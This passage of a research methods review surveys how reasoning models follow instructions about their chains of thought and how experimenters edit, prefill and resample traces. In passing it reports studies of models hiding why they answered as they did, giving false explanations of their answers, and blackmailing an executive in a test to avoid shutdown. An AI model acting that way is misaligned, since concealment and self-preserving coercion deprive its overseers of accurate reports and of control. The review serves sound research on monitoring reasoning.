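The models followed instructions less often on harder sets of questions. Kwon and colleagues found a positive correlation between a model's accuracy on each set and its compliance in the trace for all six models, ranging from 0.387 to 0.863. The correlation stayed positive after they adjusted for trace length.

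However, there were only five sets of questions, and with five points a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. None of these did. The correlations have the same sign for all six models, but the models were tested on the same questions with the same rules, so these aren't six independent results. If the pattern is real, an experimenter who discards the traces that break the rules will be left with too many easy questions.

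Harder problems probably reduce compliance in the answer too. Qwen3-235B's answers were 69.8 points more compliant than its traces on GSM8K, but only 26.2 points more compliant on AIME. If its traces were also less compliant on AIME, as the correlation suggests, compliance in its answers must have dropped by more than 43 points. The limit of 16,384 tokens per output may have contributed to this drop, because a long trace can use up the limit before the answer begins.

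When a trace broke the rule, Kwon and colleagues told the model so, showed it the trace and asked the question again. Compliance rose by an average of 16.6 points but stayed below 45% for every model. Compliance with the word limit improved most, though the researchers warn against giving this gain much weight. A model often reasons less on the second try because it already has its earlier work, so it can meet the limit without having become better at following instructions.

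They also tried to train the skill directly by fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B on 238 of its own traces, which a program or another model had rewritten to follow the rules. Overall compliance rose from 11% to 27%. Compliance with the capitals rule rose from zero to 35%, but with JSON it reached only 9%. Accuracy fell from 77% to 73%, a difference of about 12 questions. A longer run with another 715 examples raised compliance to 44% and lowered accuracy to 68%.

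### Placing one sentence, and a larger test

A simpler request gives similar results. In *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025) wanted to change how reasoning models approach a problem and measure the effect on accuracy. To check whether instructions could change the reasoning at all, they asked open models to begin their reasoning with "I am a large language model." and then answer the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond.

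Only Qwen3-8B and Magistral-Small did so more than half the time, and only slightly more. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote the sentence in about 90% of cases, but mostly at the end of its trace. Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B tended to put it at the start of the answer. Qwen3-1.7B almost never wrote it anywhere.

The sentence is out of place in a solution to a chemistry problem, so Chen and colleagues also tried one about checking that the model had understood the question, but the failures persisted. Compliance also depended on the subject, even in the models that did comparatively well. Magistral-Small followed the instruction more often on coding questions than on mathematics, while Qwen3-8B did better on mathematics. A pilot test on one subject may therefore be a poor guide to whether the same instruction will work on another.

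The largest test of this kind is CoT-Control, which Yueh-Han, McCarthy and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*. It pairs problems with instructions to leave something out of the trace, add something to it, or change its style. An instruction might forbid a particular word or require the model to number every sentence. Yueh-Han and colleagues tested 13 models, which, according to *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026), largely failed to follow such instructions in their traces but readily followed them in their answers.

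Larger models controlled their traces better. Compliance was lower when models reasoned for longer and when the problems were harder. ReasonIF had found weaker evidence for the effect of difficulty. Yueh-Han and colleagues also tracked a model from the open OLMo-3 family through reinforcement learning, and its compliance fell more than tenfold. Tracking one model through training is more informative than comparing finished models from different companies, which differ in many other ways.

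### Possible explanations

#### Rewards that depend on the answer

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as DeepSeek used it for R1-Zero, a correct answer earns the same reward whatever the reasoning looks like. Suppose a prompt asks the model to reason in capitals. An output that follows this instruction and one that ignores it earn the same reward if both reach the right answer, so training does not favour following the instruction. If writing in capitals makes mistakes even slightly more common, training will favour ignoring it.

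Kwon and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it. It fits well with the fall in compliance during OLMo-3's reinforcement learning, but something else about the training could have caused that fall. A proper test would train two copies of one model on the same problems and reward only one copy for following instructions about its reasoning trace.

DeepSeek-R1's perfect score on the language instructions also suggests that the training reward matters. Its training included an extra reward for keeping the reasoning trace in one language. The same model never obeyed the rules about JSON and capitals, which had no such reward. But this compares different skills within one model, and following a language instruction may simply be easier than writing JSON while solving a problem.

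#### Instruction training that covers only the answer

Models may also lack practice at following instructions about their reasoning, because the examples in instruction tuning normally show the answer the user reads, not the trace. A model trained this way might apply any instruction about wording to its answer. Kwon and colleagues note that earlier tests of instruction following also covered only the answer.

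The behaviour of Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B is consistent with this explanation. Both wrote the required sentence at the beginning of the answer instead of the beginning of the reasoning. The fine-tuning result also suggests that practice matters, because training on 238 examples more than doubled GPT-OSS-20B's compliance. But extra training could help regardless of what caused the original problem, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

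#### Work that has to happen in the trace

A reasoning model uses its trace to solve the problem, and a rule about wording could interfere with that. For example, forbidding the word "force" in a mechanics problem makes the working awkward to write. An easy question needs less working, so the rule may be easier to follow. The results on difficulty from ReasonIF and CoT-Control support this idea, but they are correlations, and harder questions differ from easy ones in other ways.

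Question difficulty can't be the main reason models fail to follow instructions, because they also disobey on easy questions. Van Deventer and colleagues used 240 question-instruction pairs, 224 of which involved commonsense questions or science questions from ARC-Challenge. Qwen3-32B still wrote hardly anything in Spanish or in capitals when told to.

#### The first few tokens

Van Deventer and colleagues found and experimentally tested a more specific cause. Many reasoning models begin nearly every trace the same way. With no instruction about the trace, Qwen3-32B gave "Okay" a 99.89% probability of being the first token, and OLMo-3.1-32B gave it 99.52%. With an instruction, these probabilities fell only to 99.40% and 98.48%.

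That first word breaks the rule that requires capitals, and it is a poor start for a trace in Spanish. The instruction raised the probability of a suitable opening for every model and task the researchers examined this way. But the total probability of all suitable openings stayed below 0.25%, so fewer than one trace in 400 would have started correctly.

To find out whether the opening caused the later failures, the researchers stopped both models from choosing "Okay" or "Alright" as the first token. The models could begin with anything else and continued as normal. Average compliance over eight tasks rose from 7.8% to 25.4% for Qwen and from 2.9% to 22.5% for OLMo. Six of the tasks show how uneven the effect was, with scores in percent:

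| Instruction for the trace | Qwen3-32B, usual opening | Qwen3-32B, opening banned | OLMo-3.1-32B, usual opening | OLMo-3.1-32B, opening banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write in Spanish | 3 | 51 | 6 | 78 |
| Write in capitals | 3 | 10 | 5 | 57 |
| Number the sentences | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| End each sentence with a given word | 6 | 20 | 2 | 5 |
| Leave out a given word | 32 | 42 | 6 | 2 |
| Avoid the first person | 14 | 47 | 2 | 13 |

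Banning two words at a single position made OLMo write most of its reasoning in Spanish. Evidently the model could follow the instruction to reason in Spanish, but its habitual opening had been preventing it. Van Deventer and colleagues suggest that a trace that starts by violating the instruction sets a pattern that the model then continues.

Numbering hardly improved when the model couldn't write "Okay", but this isn't strong evidence against the explanation, because the model may choose another ordinary word instead of starting with "1". Prefilling a suitable first token raised Qwen's score on numbering from zero to 79%.

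The opening of a trace explains much less about whether a model follows instructions to leave something out. A trace can begin with "Okay" and still avoid a forbidden word, so there is no obvious reason a different opening would help. Banning the usual opening had little effect on how often OLMo left out a given word, and prefilling one token did not help either model do so.

Some of the earlier failures need another explanation. Chen and colleagues counted a model as obeying if the required sentence appeared anywhere in the first 100 words of the trace, so a model could write "Okay" first and still pass. The closing notice in ReasonIF comes at the end of the trace, yet before fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B never wrote it as instructed. Van Deventer and colleagues tested finished models, so their experiment can't show when in training the fixed openings appeared, or whether they contributed to the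 fall in OLMo-3's compliance.

### Newer models obey some instructions

ReasonIF tested models from 2025, and its zeros for capitals no longer describe all open models. Van Deventer and colleagues also gave their eight tasks to a panel of twelve models, using the instruction alone with no change to the opening. The table shows scores for seven of the models on five of the tasks, in percent:

| Model | Start each sentence with a given word | Capitals | Spanish | Leave out a given word | Avoid the first person |
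|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 23 | 6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5 | 15 | 10 | 18 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 7 | 29 | 88 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2 | 8 | 13 | 33 | 61 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 14 | 82 | 74 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 17 | 75 | 96 | 0 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 74 | 23 | 47 | 57 | 81 |

Part of the improvement on capitals comes from the scoring. Van Deventer and colleagues gave partial credit for the first three tasks, so a trace with 75% of its letters in capitals scored 75%. Under ReasonIF's scoring, a single lower-case letter would have made the same trace fail. With partial credit, Qwen3-32B's score of 3% means it didn't follow the instruction, since about 3% of the letters in ordinary English text are capitals. But scoring can't explain why Qwen3.6-27B did so much better than Qwen3-32B on the same test.

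Size doesn't explain that difference either, because the newer model is slightly smaller. Size also predicts little across companies in this table. GPT-OSS-120B has more than four times as many parameters as Qwen3.6-27B but scored far lower on capitals and Spanish. The advantage of larger models in CoT-Control could still hold among models with similar training.

Some models that obeyed instructions about style almost never left out a forbidden word, and DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.6-27B both scored zero at this. Across the twelve models, scores on the six tasks about style or added text had an average correlation of 0.61 with each other and −0.29 with scores on the two omission tasks. Twelve models are too few to establish the negative relationship, but the results give no reason to expect a model that obeys one kind of instruction to obey the other.

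The zeros may partly reflect how models begin to reason. A trace often restates the request, and a model that writes "I must avoid the word 'energy'" has just used the word. The researchers' prompt also told models not to mention the restriction, but a single use of the word was enough to score zero. A model could therefore score zero for restating the request, even if it avoided the word in the rest of its reasoning. Checking where in the trace the word appears would show whether this happened.

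### Why the findings on training disagree

Controllability fell during OLMo-3's training, but more reinforcement learning does not always make traces harder to control. In November 2026, OpenAI found in a study of each stage of a model's development that both reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase controllability.

The same method may lower compliance in one model and raise it in another because the effect depends on what the training rewards, though this is a conjecture. When only a correct answer to a mathematics problem earns a reward, an instruction about the trace is at best irrelevant. Training on a wider range of tasks could reward a model for keeping track of detailed instructions, and that habit might carry over to instructions about the trace.

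Kwon and colleagues provide more direct evidence on data generated by models. They fine-tuned on reasoning traces that GPT-OSS-20B had written and software had then rewritten to follow the rules. Most training data won't have been rewritten this way, but if some of its traces happen to follow instructions, they could teach the same skill more slowly.

According to 凤凰网科技, the December 2026 AISI report also found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. This seems to conflict with the zeros for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.6-27B, but differences between the tests could explain the discrepancy.

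One difference is that AISI tests leading models before release, while the panel of twelve consisted of open models. Results also varied widely within the panel, where GLM-5.2 left out the forbidden word 57% of the time. Leading models may therefore have improved even though some open families have not. Qwen's score on this task, for example, fell from 23% with Qwen3-32B to zero with Qwen3.6-27B.

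Two tests that ask a model to leave something out of its reasoning can also give very different scores just because one forbids something that the working needs. A model can solve most problems without the word "therefore", but it will struggle to add up a restaurant bill without mentioning any prices.

Reasoning traces also differ in length, which affects every rule that a single slip can break. 凤凰网科技 adds that even recent models struggled to keep leaving the content out when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. Slips accumulate over a long trace, as reasoning errors do. If a model had a 5% chance of slipping in every 1,000 words, it would complete only 21% of 30,000-word traces without a slip. A score from short traces can therefore greatly overestimate how reliably a model follows the rule in long ones.

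AISI's result also applies only to tests in which the model received an explicit instruction, and the report gave no figures for how often models leave things out in ordinary use. This restriction matters less to experimenters than the length of the reasoning, because they give explicit instructions anyway. An instruction to keep a word out of the reasoning may well work with a recent model on an easy question that takes a few hundred words, but it is much more likely to fail on a contest problem that takes 20,000 words.

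## How to run experiments on chains of thought

Experiments on chains of thought mostly test either whether the written steps cause the answer, so that different steps would have led to a different answer, or whether the steps include what caused it, such as a hint or bias in the prompt. Steps can cause the answer without including everything that influenced it. For example, if a prompt suggests option B and the model writes a slanted argument for B, the argument may well have produced the answer, but readers wouldn't learn from it that the prompt suggested B.

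An experimenter can test whether the steps cause the answer by changing them and checking whether the answer changes. To test whether the chain honestly reports what caused the answer, they plant a known cause and check whether the chain mentions it. Turpin and colleagues did this with exemplars whose answer was always A. Both tests are harder with reasoning models, because an instruction often fails to change the trace.

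### Four ways to interfere with a chain

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced the now-classic interventions in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They used a 175-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences to be a helpful assistant. It was not a reasoning model, and they elicited its chains by including "Let's think step by step" in the prompt. They sampled 100 chains per question on eight multiple-choice tests, and the chains averaged four sentences.

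In one question, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly calculated that 0.24 × 0.3, or 7.2%, of the population own at least four. The interventions work like this:

| Intervention | What the model receives | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting the chain short | Only the first sentence or two, then a request for the answer | Whether the later steps matter |
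| Inserting a mistake | "20% of those people" instead of 24%, after which the model continues the chain | Whether the model uses the content of a step |
| Paraphrasing | The opening sentences in other words, after which the model continues | Whether the exact wording matters |
| Filler | Rows of dots instead of a chain | Whether extra computation is enough |

With the mistake in place, the model calculated 6%. That wasn't one of the options, so it chose 4.67%.

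For the first two interventions, Lanham and colleagues measured how often the altered chain led to a different answer from the original, averaged over the points where they cut or spoiled it. A score of 0 means that the answer never changed, and 1 means that it always did. Five of the eight tests show the range:

| Test | Score when cut short | Score with a mistake | Accuracy without a chain (%) | Accuracy with a chain (%) |
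|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (school and professional subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The model relied on its chain for algebra but hardly at all for easy science questions. A model can also rely on its chain without benefiting much from it. On LogiQA, the steps changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point, so they must have made nearly as many answers wrong as they corrected.

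Filler didn't improve accuracy on any test, which agrees with the earlier experiment by Wei and colleagues. Paraphrasing made little difference, so the model probably wasn't storing useful information in its choice of words.

On seven of the eight tests, writing a chain changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than it changed the 175-billion-parameter model's, presumably because the larger model could answer more of the questions without steps. A finding that a model relies on its chain for a task may therefore not hold for a stronger model.

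An unchanged answer is harder to interpret than a changed one. The model may not have used the chain, or it may have corrected the inserted mistake. The inserted sentence may also not have contained a mistake, since Lanham and colleagues judged only that at least 80% of these sentences contained a plausible error.

### Choosing a model

A base or instruction-tuned model prompted with few-shot exemplars produces short, similarly structured chains that are easy to cut, edit and compare. However, these chains may not represent those of current systems.

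Prompted chains and reasoning traces differ in training as well as length. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out that an instruction-tuned model's chain is part of its visible output, so training pushes it to look helpful and harmless like everything else the model writes. Training shapes a reasoning trace mostly according to how it contributes to a rewarded answer. So a result about whether a prompted chain's causes appear in its text may not carry over to reasoning traces.

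Reasoning models are more representative, but the style of their traces varies. Chen and colleagues could tell the traces of the smallest Qwen3 model from those of Qwen3-32B with 80% to 93% accuracy. Smaller models more often repeated information and reasoned in circles. When the researchers brought the smaller models' style closer to that of the largest, accuracy on GPQA improved by 3.3% to 5.7%. Style can affect accuracy, so an experimenter who changes the style by accident may attribute the gain to something else.

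The choice of model should depend on the claim being tested. Instruction-tuned models are good enough for showing that a model can use written steps to do a calculation, but claims about the systems people now use need a reasoning model. Some open models, such as Qwen3-4B, let users switch the reasoning trace on or off, so an experimenter can compare the two modes without changing the weights.

### When the prompt also changes the length

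Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether formal language makes a model reason worse. They run 100 questions with a plain prompt and again with one that asks for formal reasoning. These invented results divide the traces by length:

| Traces | Plain prompt | Formal prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 12 right out of 20 (60%) | 42 right out of 70 (60%) |
| Long | 72 right out of 80 (90%) | 27 right out of 30 (90%) |
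| All | 84% | 69% |

The formal prompt lowers accuracy by 15 points, but traces of similar length are equally accurate under both prompts. Formal language may lower accuracy only by making the model stop sooner. The 15-point drop is still the right figure for deciding whether to use the formal prompt, but these results are not evidence that formal language impairs reasoning at a given length.

Sorting the traces by length afterwards can still give a misleading comparison, because length also depends on the difficulty of the question. The plain prompt's 20 short traces probably come from easy questions, while the formal prompt's 70 must include harder ones, so equal accuracy in that row could mean that the formal traces were better. It's safer to control length in advance, by giving both prompts the same limit or comparing answers after the same number of tokens.

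In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) paraphrased the traces of nine open reasoning models. The models continued in the paraphrase's more confident style. About 8% of their sentences expressed doubt, such as "let me check", compared with about 15% in ordinary traces. Seven models wrote traces that were 22% to 62% shorter, while the other two wrote much longer ones. Paraphrasing also lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit.

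Von Recum and colleagues think accuracy fell because the chains lost their expressions of doubt. This is plausible, but the wording and length changed at the same time, so any of the three could be the cause. Lanham and colleagues had found no drop in accuracy, perhaps because a four-sentence chain contains little doubt to remove.

### Methods for reasoning models

#### Prefilling and editing

If instructions fail, an experimenter can write part of the trace directly. The simplest way is to prefill the opening, as Van Deventer and colleagues did. This controls only the opening, so the experimenter still has to check the rest.

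Editing starts from a trace that the model has already written. Von Recum and colleagues used 600 mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems that every model in the study had solved. Their procedure was:

1. Cut the model's trace at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length.
2. Alter the text before the cut. Six of the seven edits affected only the latest step, for example by adding a correct step from another model, a false fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The paraphrase rewrote everything up to that point.
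3. Let the model continue eight times.
4. Count the problem as solved if at least five of the eight answers are right.

The models nearly always recovered, though the smallest did so less often. After a passage about slavery in the United States, one model wrote that the problem was about a two-digit number and returned to it. When an edit affects a model's reasoning in this way, an unchanged answer doesn't show that the trace is irrelevant. Recovery also took extra tokens, and the Wikipedia text made traces 53% to 665% longer.

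Such experiments need a control in which the trace is cut at the same point and resumed without an edit. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, for example, wrote traces about five times as long even when the edited step was correct, and stopping and restarting the model may have caused most of that increase. The control would show how much. It would also allow for luck, since a model may have solved some of the selected problems only by chance the first time.

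#### Sampling many continuations

A single continuation shows only one way a trace could have gone. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) sample about 100 continuations from the same point, count how often each answer appears, then repeat this from the next sentence. If an answer's share jumps after a sentence, that sentence probably matters.

They used this method to study hints that a model follows without mentioning them. They chose 40 MMLU questions on which a remark such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)" made a DeepSeek-R1 distilled model favour a wrong answer. For each question, they took a trace that reached the hinted answer and didn't mention the professor. They then removed the hint from the prompt and prefilled the response with the first sentence of that trace, then the first two, and so on, sampling 100 continuations each time.

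The hinted answer usually became more common gradually, so the steps helped cause it, even though the hint didn't appear in them. The hint had influenced many small choices, so there was typically no single false step to find. One of these choices was whether to reconsider, and "Wait" appeared 30% less often in traces written with a hint.

If an experimenter removes a sentence from a chain of thought, the model may write the same idea again later. Macar and colleagues therefore keep resampling until the idea stays out, and count how many attempts it takes. In a test where models blackmailed an executive to avoid being shut down, sentences about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts and had almost no effect on the decision, while sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect.

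The drawback is the number of continuations required. At 100 per sentence, a trace of 150 sentences needs 15,000. Even then, a share near 50% has a standard error of five percentage points, so a difference of less than about 14 points between neighbouring sentences could be due to chance.

#### Length limits

On an open reasoning model, the experimenter can cut a chain short by stopping the trace after a fixed number of tokens, inserting the marker that ends it and sampling an answer. This measures how the model answers when interrupted, which may be worse than how it would answer if it had planned a short solution. A fixed limit also interrupts a larger share of hard questions than of easy ones.

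Closed models offer less control. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, the effort setting is only soft guidance. The maximum number of tokens is a strict limit, but it covers the trace and the answer together, so a long trace can leave no room for an answer.

#### Fine-tuning on the wanted form

Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned a model on traces in the required form, which made it follow that form more often but reduced its accuracy somewhat. The fine-tuned model may differ from the released one in more than the form of its traces. Fine-tuning a second copy of the released model on the same number of ordinary traces would show which changes come from the form and which from the extra training.

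#### Keeping only the traces that comply

The cheapest method is to give the instruction and discard every trace that breaks it. This can create an effect where none exists. Suppose that an instruction to avoid commas has no influence on accuracy, but that the model follows it more often on easy questions:

| Questions | Accuracy (%) | Traces that comply | Correct answers among those |
|---|---|---|---|
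| 100 easy | 95 | 60 | 57 |
| 100 hard | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| All 200 | 72.5 | 80 | 67 (84%) |

An experimenter who keeps only the 80 compliant traces gets 84% accuracy, compared with 72.5% without the instruction, and may conclude that commas are bad for reasoning. Comparing results on the same question with and without the instruction removes much of this selection bias but not all, because a model may comply mainly in runs where it happens to find a quick solution.

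Medical researchers face the same problem when patients don't take their pills, and they usually compare patients by the treatment they were assigned. The equivalent here is to score every output under the prompt that produced it, whether or not it followed the instruction. This keeps the comparison fair but dilutes the measured effect. If 40% of traces comply, a ten-point effect on those traces would appear as about four points overall, assuming the instruction had no effect on the others.

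Filtering is reasonable when the claim is limited to the cases that remain. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (Li, Damianou and colleagues, 2025) kept only cases in which injected errors affected the model's decision, in order to study traces that the model relies on. It also expressed each position as a fraction of the trace's length to line up edits in long and short traces.

### An example: hints placed in the trace

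In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning traces affect a model's answers and whether the model reports that effect. They wrote 50 requests for lists of five, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one item that the models almost always included, such as Einstein in the list of scientists.

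They then prefilled the trace with a reason to leave that item out. An extreme hint was a first-person statement that the model must avoid Einstein because he was human and it hated humans. A plausible hint was that pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name. The experiment produced 45,000 samples, with 100 outputs per request from each of three open models, in three conditions (no hint, extreme hint and plausible hint).

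The researchers also asked the models why they hadn't mentioned the item. A reply counted as an acknowledgement only if it gave the injected reason and presented it as the model's own. Another language model judged the replies, and its verdicts agreed well with those of human annotators. The results, in percent, were:

| Model | Item included, no hint | Item included, extreme hint | Item included, plausible hint | Acknowledged extreme hint | Acknowledged plausible hint |
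|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7 | 26.4 | 43.6 | 5.1 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8 | 8.1 | 7.1 | 17.9 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6 | 7.8 | 13.9 | 1.0 | 14.2 |

The hints lowered the item's frequency by 56 to 93 points, so text in a trace can change an answer. On average across the three models, 92% of replies did not acknowledge the extreme hint, and 60% did not acknowledge the plausible one. The models often gave other reasons, such as representing a range of fields.

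The paper is unclear about which outputs were followed by the follow-up question. One passage limits it to outputs that left the item out, while another applies it to all 30,000 outputs with a hint. If it was applied to all of them, DeepSeek-R1 was asked to explain Einstein's absence from many lists that included him. Its 35.3% for plausible hints would then rise to as much as 63% if only the cases where the hint had worked were counted. For extreme hints, the same correction only raises 5.1% to about 7%, so the main finding still holds.

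In this experiment, the trace contained the reason Einstein was missing, and only the model's later explanation was unfaithful. The study is therefore a good argument against relying on a model's account of its own answer, but it isn't evidence that traces hide the reasons for answers.

Hao and colleagues interpret the replies as systematic concealment. They found that internal activity in Qwen3-8B during the false explanations partly matched a pattern associated with flattery. But the correlation they report, 0.56, is the highest for any item, so it is a weak guide to the typical case.

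They also put an extreme hint in different places when asking DeepSeek-R1 for the most important American presidents. When the hint was in the user's message, the model wrote that the user had asked it to leave out Lincoln. When the hint was in the reasoning trace, the model treated the omission as its own decision and later gave the user historical reasons for it. This case is weaker evidence than it seems, because the hint described the omission as the model's "own decision" and the system prompt stated that the trace was private.

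### Text the model would not have written

One objection to edited traces is that they test how a model handles strange text, which may have little to do with how it normally reasons. For example, a model is unlikely to write, unprompted, that it must avoid Einstein because it hates humans. If researchers insert that sentence, the model might detect the tampering and behave differently, or it might ignore the sentence because it doesn't fit.

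Models' ability to recognise altered traces seems to be a minor problem for experiments, at least with open models. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered half of the traces and warned four models that a trace might have been changed. The models' judgements were usually only a little better than guessing, even when the researchers had deleted the second half of a trace. Without the warning, the models did no better than chance. They were also no better at spotting changes to their own traces than to another model's.

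The models found inserted irrelevant steps more easily than any other edit. When told that someone had inserted one, they located it in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases on one test, compared with a few percent for a deleted or paraphrased step.

Stronger models may be better at detecting altered text. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 14 models on conversations in which another source had replaced one of the assistant's earlier replies. When asked to compare a replaced reply with an original one, Claude Opus 4.6 rated the replaced one as more suspicious about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When asked only to continue the conversation, the models almost never mentioned the change. The study replaced replies rather than traces, so its results may not apply to traces, but an experimenter should search the outputs for remarks about tampering.

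There is better evidence that models disregard text that doesn't fit. In the blackmail test, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences meant to discourage the model, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Some were handwritten, and others came from another model or the same model in a different context. All three kinds had small, unstable effects.

The researchers then sampled many possible next sentences from the model at that point and kept those with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects than the handwritten sentences and in some cases eliminated blackmail. They left the surrounding text unchanged 11% of the time, compared with 25% for handwritten sentences. The comparison isn't perfect, because the model's own sentence may also contain a change of plan that the handwritten one lacks.

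The objection is therefore much stronger against a null result, because a more natural edit might have had an effect where a clumsy one had none. When a clumsy edit moves an answer by 90 points, as Hao and colleagues' hints did, the answer clearly can depend on the trace, though ordinary reasoning may have less influence than a blunt order. Resampled sentences are worth the extra compute when the experimenter wants to estimate the size of an effect or claim that there isn't one.

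### Access to traces

Most of these methods require reading the raw trace and writing into it, which in practice means using an open model. According to Napa and colleagues, the developers of leading closed models did not support prefilling the trace as of May 2026.

Anthropic's documentation from late November 2026 confirms this for the company's newest models and describes several other restrictions:

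| What an experimenter might want | What Anthropic allows |
|---|---|
| Read the raw trace | No. Users get a summary written by a different model, or an empty block |
| Turn the trace off | Not on Claude Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2. Possible on Haiku 5.5 at high effort or below |
| Ask for the reasoning in the answer instead | Several models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, may refuse |
| Prefill the reply | Returns an error on Fable 5 and 5.1 |
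| Edit a trace and send it back | Users must return traces unchanged, and the full text is encrypted |

Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* reports the error for prefilled replies, and also says that Fable 5.1 preserves a trace only within the conversation that produced it. Some accounts also get an error if they change the messages before an earlier trace, according to an Anthropic support article. The temperature may be fixed too, since LiteLLM, a tool for connecting to many models, reports that Fable 5.1 rejects any setting other than the default.

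A summary can't replace the trace in these experiments, because the summary's wording, length and language partly reflect the model that wrote it. Experimenters can still estimate the length of a hidden trace. Anthropic charges for every token in the trace, so subtracting the visible answer's tokens from the billed output tokens gives roughly the right number. Experimenters can also vary the prompt or the effort level and measure accuracy. On Haiku 5.5, they can turn the trace off and prompt the model to write out its steps in the visible answer, much as Lanham and colleagues did.

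### What to report

Other people can repeat or judge an experiment on chains of thought only if the report includes the following:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, date of the test, and whether the chain was raw text or a summary |
| Prompt | The full text, including the system prompt, the layout and anything prefilled |
| Exemplars | Every exemplar in order, and how the experimenter chose them |
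| Settings | Temperature, reasoning effort and token limit, with the share of outputs that reached the limit |
| Answer extraction | The exact rule or second prompt, and the share of answers it couldn't read |
| Samples | The number of questions, the number of tries at each, and how much the results varied |
| Compliance | The share of traces that followed the instruction, for each prompt and level of difficulty |
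| Trace length | The median and spread for each prompt, even if length isn't the subject |
| Exclusions | How many outputs the experimenter dropped and why, with the results for all outputs |
| Edits | The inserted text, its position and source, and the results for traces resumed without an edit |

Publishing the raw outputs as well lets others apply a different extraction rule or definition of compliance without paying to run the models again.
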